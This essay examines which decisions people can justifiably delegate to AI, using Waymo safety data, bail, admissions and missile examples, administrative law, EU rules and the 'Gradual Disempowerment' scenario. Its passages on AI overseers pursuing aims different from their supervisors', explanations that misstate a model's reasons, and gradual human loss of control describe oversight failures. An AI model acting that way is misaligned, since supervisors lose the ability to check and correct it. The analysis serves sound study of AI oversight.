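In principle, people may delegate a decision to a machine if it isn't a choice of basic values and they have no other reason to keep it. Delegating it now is justified only if there is also evidence that a particular machine passes Moor's instrumental test. What people have already delegated doesn't show what is justified, because a company can delegate a decision without evidence or keep one that a machine would make better.

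Decisions about basic values are rare, so Moor's limit applies to only a few decisions. This doesn't show that many of the others would pass his test, and some of them also involve hidden choices about priorities.

### Software and driverless cars

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some of their projects are much larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Most decisions in such a project are about means. They are also fairly easy to check, since the new program should do whatever the old one did, and engineers can keep the old one until they are satisfied. Decisions are harder to check when an agent designs something new from a vague request, because there is no old program to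 compare it with.

Moor imagined driverless cars, and Waymo now runs them as taxis in 15 American cities. It gives more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. The company says its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of just over 1,000.

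Waymo has an interest in the answer, so an outside comparison is more useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*. The two sets of records don't match, because companies must report even minor crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government, while the figures for human drivers come from police reports. So Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of all crashes involving highly automated vehicles met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

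On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles. The cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. We would expect this pattern if the software drives better, since it has more control over whether it hits the vehicle in front than over whether it is hit from behind. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

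On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, and that safety problems had halted its California freeway rides once before in 2026.

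The crash figures don't show that the department was wrong. A car with an excellent average record can still handle closed lanes badly, and people may be working in those lanes. But if Waymo's advantage were the same on freeways, which these figures don't establish, the ban would lead to about 2.8 more crashes for every million freeway miles that people drove instead. The department had to weigh a known fault against an uncertain reduction in crashes, and it can lift the ban if Waymo fixes the fault. Officials could still withdraw the company's permission to use the road, even though passengers could not override the cars.

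### What workers want to hand over

Driving is a single task, but most jobs involve many. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) covers 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, all of them done on a computer at least once a month, such as analysing a borrower's credit data. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts judged what agents could do.

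The workers first thought about job losses and how much they enjoyed each task. They then rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. In the arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks.

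Agents' ability to do a task correlated only weakly (0.17) with workers' desire to hand it over. Shao and colleagues put tasks that agents can do in the "green light" zone if workers want to hand them over, and in the "red light" zone if workers would rather keep them. Actual use did not follow workers' wishes either, as the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the Claude chatbot around the start of 2025. Shao and colleagues also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they might automate, and 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not particularly want to give up.

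Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needed, from none to continuous. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. We can't tell from the ratings whether the workers were protecting their jobs or knew about parts of the work that the experts overlooked.

The 46.1% is therefore not an estimate of how much work people should automate. For example, a credit analyst may be glad to hand over checks that borrowers would rather she did herself. The experts' ratings of what agents could do are also out of date. The experts rated mathematics as one of only two occupations where most tasks needed continuous human involvement, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in the field.

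### Five decisions compared

Having considered what machines could do, we can ask the same four questions about very different decisions to work out what people are justified in delegating.

| | Have people set the priorities? | Has anyone shown competence? | Can people undo a mistake? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving** | Mostly, in traffic law | In some cities, but not at freeway roadworks | Not a death, but they can withdraw the cars | The company and its regulator |
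| **Bail** | Only in part | In part, because the records are incomplete | Partly | The judge |
| **School admissions** | Yes, if the rules are precise | Yes, for applying precise rules | Often, on appeal | The school authority |
| **Missile launch** | Only in outline | No | No | The political leader |
| **Amending a constitution** | Not if the amendment changes them | Not for choosing values | Yes, but with difficulty | Legislators and voters |

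Driving is a good candidate for automation, though it involves some choices about ends as well as means. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that society, not programmers, should decide whether a car protects its passengers or pedestrians first in a crash. Such dilemmas are probably rare, but slowing down near a school involves a milder trade-off, since it delays passengers to make children safer. Speed limits settle only part of this trade-off, which leaves the rest to the car's software.

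An American judge's bail decision may determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. But court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have returned for trial if released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those fail to return. Researchers can't fully score a program that would have released a different 700, because some of those defendants were in jail. They can estimate what the jailed defendants would have done by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but only if they assume that both see similar cases.

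If the legislature doesn't set the program's cut-off, someone else will decide how many harmless defendants a court may jail to prevent one crime. A later hearing can free a woman who was wrongly jailed because of the program, but it can't give her back the job she lost in the meantime. For now, these answers support using software to inform judges more than using it to replace them.

How safely school admissions can be automated depends on how precise the rules are. Suppose 160 children apply for 100 places, and the rule is that siblings of current pupils come first, followed by whoever lives nearest. A program can apply this rule, and any parent can check the result with a map. If the rule is to admit the children who would benefit most, the program has to decide what counts as a benefit, and nobody can easily check its answer. An authority that wants to automate admissions can make this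 safer by first writing more precise rules.

Precise instructions would not be enough for launching nuclear missiles. Suppose a warning system checks the sky once a minute and wrongly detects an attack once in every ten million checks. Over 50 years it would make about 26 million checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{26{,}280{,}000} \approx 93\%$$

If the system launched missiles automatically, that would mean a 93% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A guaranteed response might deter attacks, but it would have to prevent a great many wars to justify a risk of that size. The military could reduce the risk by requiring a second, independent sensor to detect the attack too, but it has no record of real attacks to show that the two sensors wouldn't fail together.

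Moor's limit rules out delegating a constitutional amendment only if the amendment changes basic values or their priorities. The American amendment that abolished slavery arguably did, but the one that moved the start of a president's term from March to January did not. A machine might well have found the best date, but it could only have proposed it. An amendment binds citizens because their representatives adopted it under agreed rules, and a machine would not gain the power to adopt one by choosing well. A bad amendment is also hard to correct, since repealing it takes the agreement of 38 of the 50 states.

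One unfavourable answer can be enough to rule out delegation, so adding up the favourable ones would be a mistake. The answers also affect each other. If people can quickly undo mistakes, they need less evidence beforehand, because they can try the machine and stop if it does badly. An authority could test admissions software on last year's applications and then run it alongside its staff for a year, but nobody can try out a missile launch this way.

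### Delegation in administrative law

Legislatures have long given decisions to people who know more than they do. In American administrative law, Congress may do this only if it gives whoever receives the power an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 Supreme Court case about tariffs. Congress had chosen the aim of equalising the costs of producing goods at home and abroad, and had told the president to adjust tariffs to the rates that would achieve it.

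This is close to Moor's division of labour, but courts have accepted much vaguer principles, such as acting in "the public interest". That phrase gives an official little help in choosing between cheaper electricity and cleaner air. A legislature can therefore satisfy the rule and still leave the agency to set most of the priorities.

Caputo applies administrative law to the use of AI in governing AI. Regulators and companies may soon want AI systems to help write and enforce the rules for other AI systems. Like a government agency, such a system could know more than the people who supervise it and also pursue aims different from theirs. Caputo thinks supervisors could borrow several safeguards:

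- On "major questions" of great importance, Congress must say explicitly that it is delegating. People might similarly keep some matters for themselves, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, or give the AI much closer instructions.
- Courts that can't judge whether a technical decision was right can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented afterwards.
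- Agencies must announce proposed rules and let the public comment. An AI system that proposed rules could likewise have to consider people's objections and respond to them.

Caputo gives the example of an AI company deciding when a model is capable enough to need thorough safety testing. He thinks an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, although an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Elsewhere he suggests that people might need to design "critical risk thresholds" themselves or closely supervise their design. These positions are compatible if the two kinds of threshold have different purposes. If the threshold for testing is too low, the company loses some time and money testing harmless models. A critical risk threshold might instead set how likely a disaster must be before the company stops work, which is a value decision because it involves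 weighing lives against the model's benefits.

The comparison with agencies is weaker when it comes to giving reasons. A court can order officials to produce their documents, but a model's explanation may not describe what led to its choice. Caputo, who describes his analysis as preliminary, hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, or for monitoring the reasoning it writes out, could eventually reveal more than courts can learn about human officials. If these methods fail, demanding reasons from an AI system could produce many plausible explanations but very little oversight.

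### Do legal limits follow values or stakes?

Some laws already restrict automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

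The word "solely" could let a bank escape the rule by having an officer sign whatever the software decides. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include software that decides school admissions and software that helps judges apply the law. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

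According to a November 2026 Voice of America report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's President Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks mentioned such an agreement.

All three limits depend more on the stakes of a decision than on the values in it. A program that calculates a pension from a fixed formula makes no value decision, but Article 22 can apply because the result affects someone's income. Software that chooses which news millions of people read may favour outrage over understanding, but Article 22 usually won't apply because each choice has little effect on any one reader. This approach is practical for lawmakers because it is easier to show that a decision took away someone's pension than that it involved a value judgement.

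Stakes alone are a poor guide to what people should decide themselves. Liu and Xu recommend letting AI act alone on low-risk tasks such as data entry, supervising it on moderate-risk ones such as content moderation, and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. Driving can kill people, so it would presumably count as high-risk. But the crash figures suggest that more people would be hurt if humans had to make the final decisions in every car. High stakes are a reason to demand better evidence, which will sometimes show that the machine is the better choice.

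Liu and Xu separately hold that people must always set an AI system's central aims, a limit close to Moor's. Such a rule covers decisions about values even when little seems to depend on them. But neither this kind of rule nor one based on stakes covers a society that delegates thousands of low-stakes decisions about means and then finds that its values have changed.

### Many small delegations

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no machine ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

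1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. As machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, machines may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
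5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. In the end, people might be unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If it got most of its money by taxing AI companies, it would have less need to. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If machines wrote, recommended and even read most of what circulated, such an idea could survive without those communities.

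In this scenario, no machine has to decide what our basic values should be, so Moor's limit would not prevent it, but the values could still shift. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a feedback loop in which language models are trained on people's behaviour, the models' advice changes that behaviour, and the next models are trained on the result. Suppose people give family 60% of the weight and career 40% when the two conflict, and each year's models give career one percentage point more than their users do. If people adopt the models' weights every year, the weights will be reversed after 20 years. Anyone who compared the models with their users in a given year would find a difference of only one point.

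Relying on the same machine can also do harm without changing anyone's values. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use one algorithm. Suppose a good candidate applies to three employers, each of which has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. All three will reject her 0.1% of the time. If they switch to the same software, which wrongly rejects only 5% of good candidates but always gives the same answer about the same person, all three will reject her 5% of the time. Each employer makes half as many mistakes, but 50 times as many good candidates are rejected by all three. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think this is inevitable, because people could use more varied or personalised systems.

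People can take such effects into account when they use Moor's test, but not easily if they apply it to one delegation at a time. Imagine 1,000 towns, each with one large employer. Automating an employer's work would benefit its town by 5 units, but would slightly weaken workers' bargaining power everywhere, harming every town by 0.01 units. An employer that considers only its own town sees a net gain of 4.99 units. If all 1,000 employers automate, each town gains 5 units but loses 10.

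A full calculation would count against each of these delegations, since the 1,000 towns together lose 10 from each. But no employer has much reason to make that calculation, and one that held back from automating might lose business to the rest. The problem is harder still if the harm begins only after the first 600 automations, because each of those 600 would pass Moor's test when judged separately. To prevent the harm, people would have to decide about the whole series.

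Kulveit and colleagues explain how disempowerment could happen, but they don't measure how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and a similar one, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. Whether a government serves its citizens also depends less on whether it needs them than the argument suggests. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and is still accountable to its voters, while rulers in some other oil-rich countries are not. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so institutions may be able to outlast the conditions that helped produce them.

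Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should view AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. If that gap persists, people will have good reason to wait longer before delegating many decisions that have fuzzy standards.

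Kapoor and colleagues do not see every delay as protective. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as a case where defending existing arrangements gets in the way of progress. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, so that it can absorb AI's failures as well as try to prevent them.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, so a slower pace does not by itself answer their argument. Whether institutions can resist the pressure to automate matters more, and the two groups disagree about this. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that grow rich from AI to use their wealth to weaken the institutions that might restrain them. Kapoor and colleagues think those institutions provide stability and that people can still improve them.

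California's freeway ban is modest evidence for the more hopeful view, because a public body took a decision back from machines even though the company wanted to continue. But three cars in a construction zone are easy to notice, while officials would have no incident to investigate if a population's priorities shifted by one point a year. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far people have lost influence. A government could start by tracking how much of its revenue still comes from people's wages, and how many employers, courts and schools depend on the same few models.
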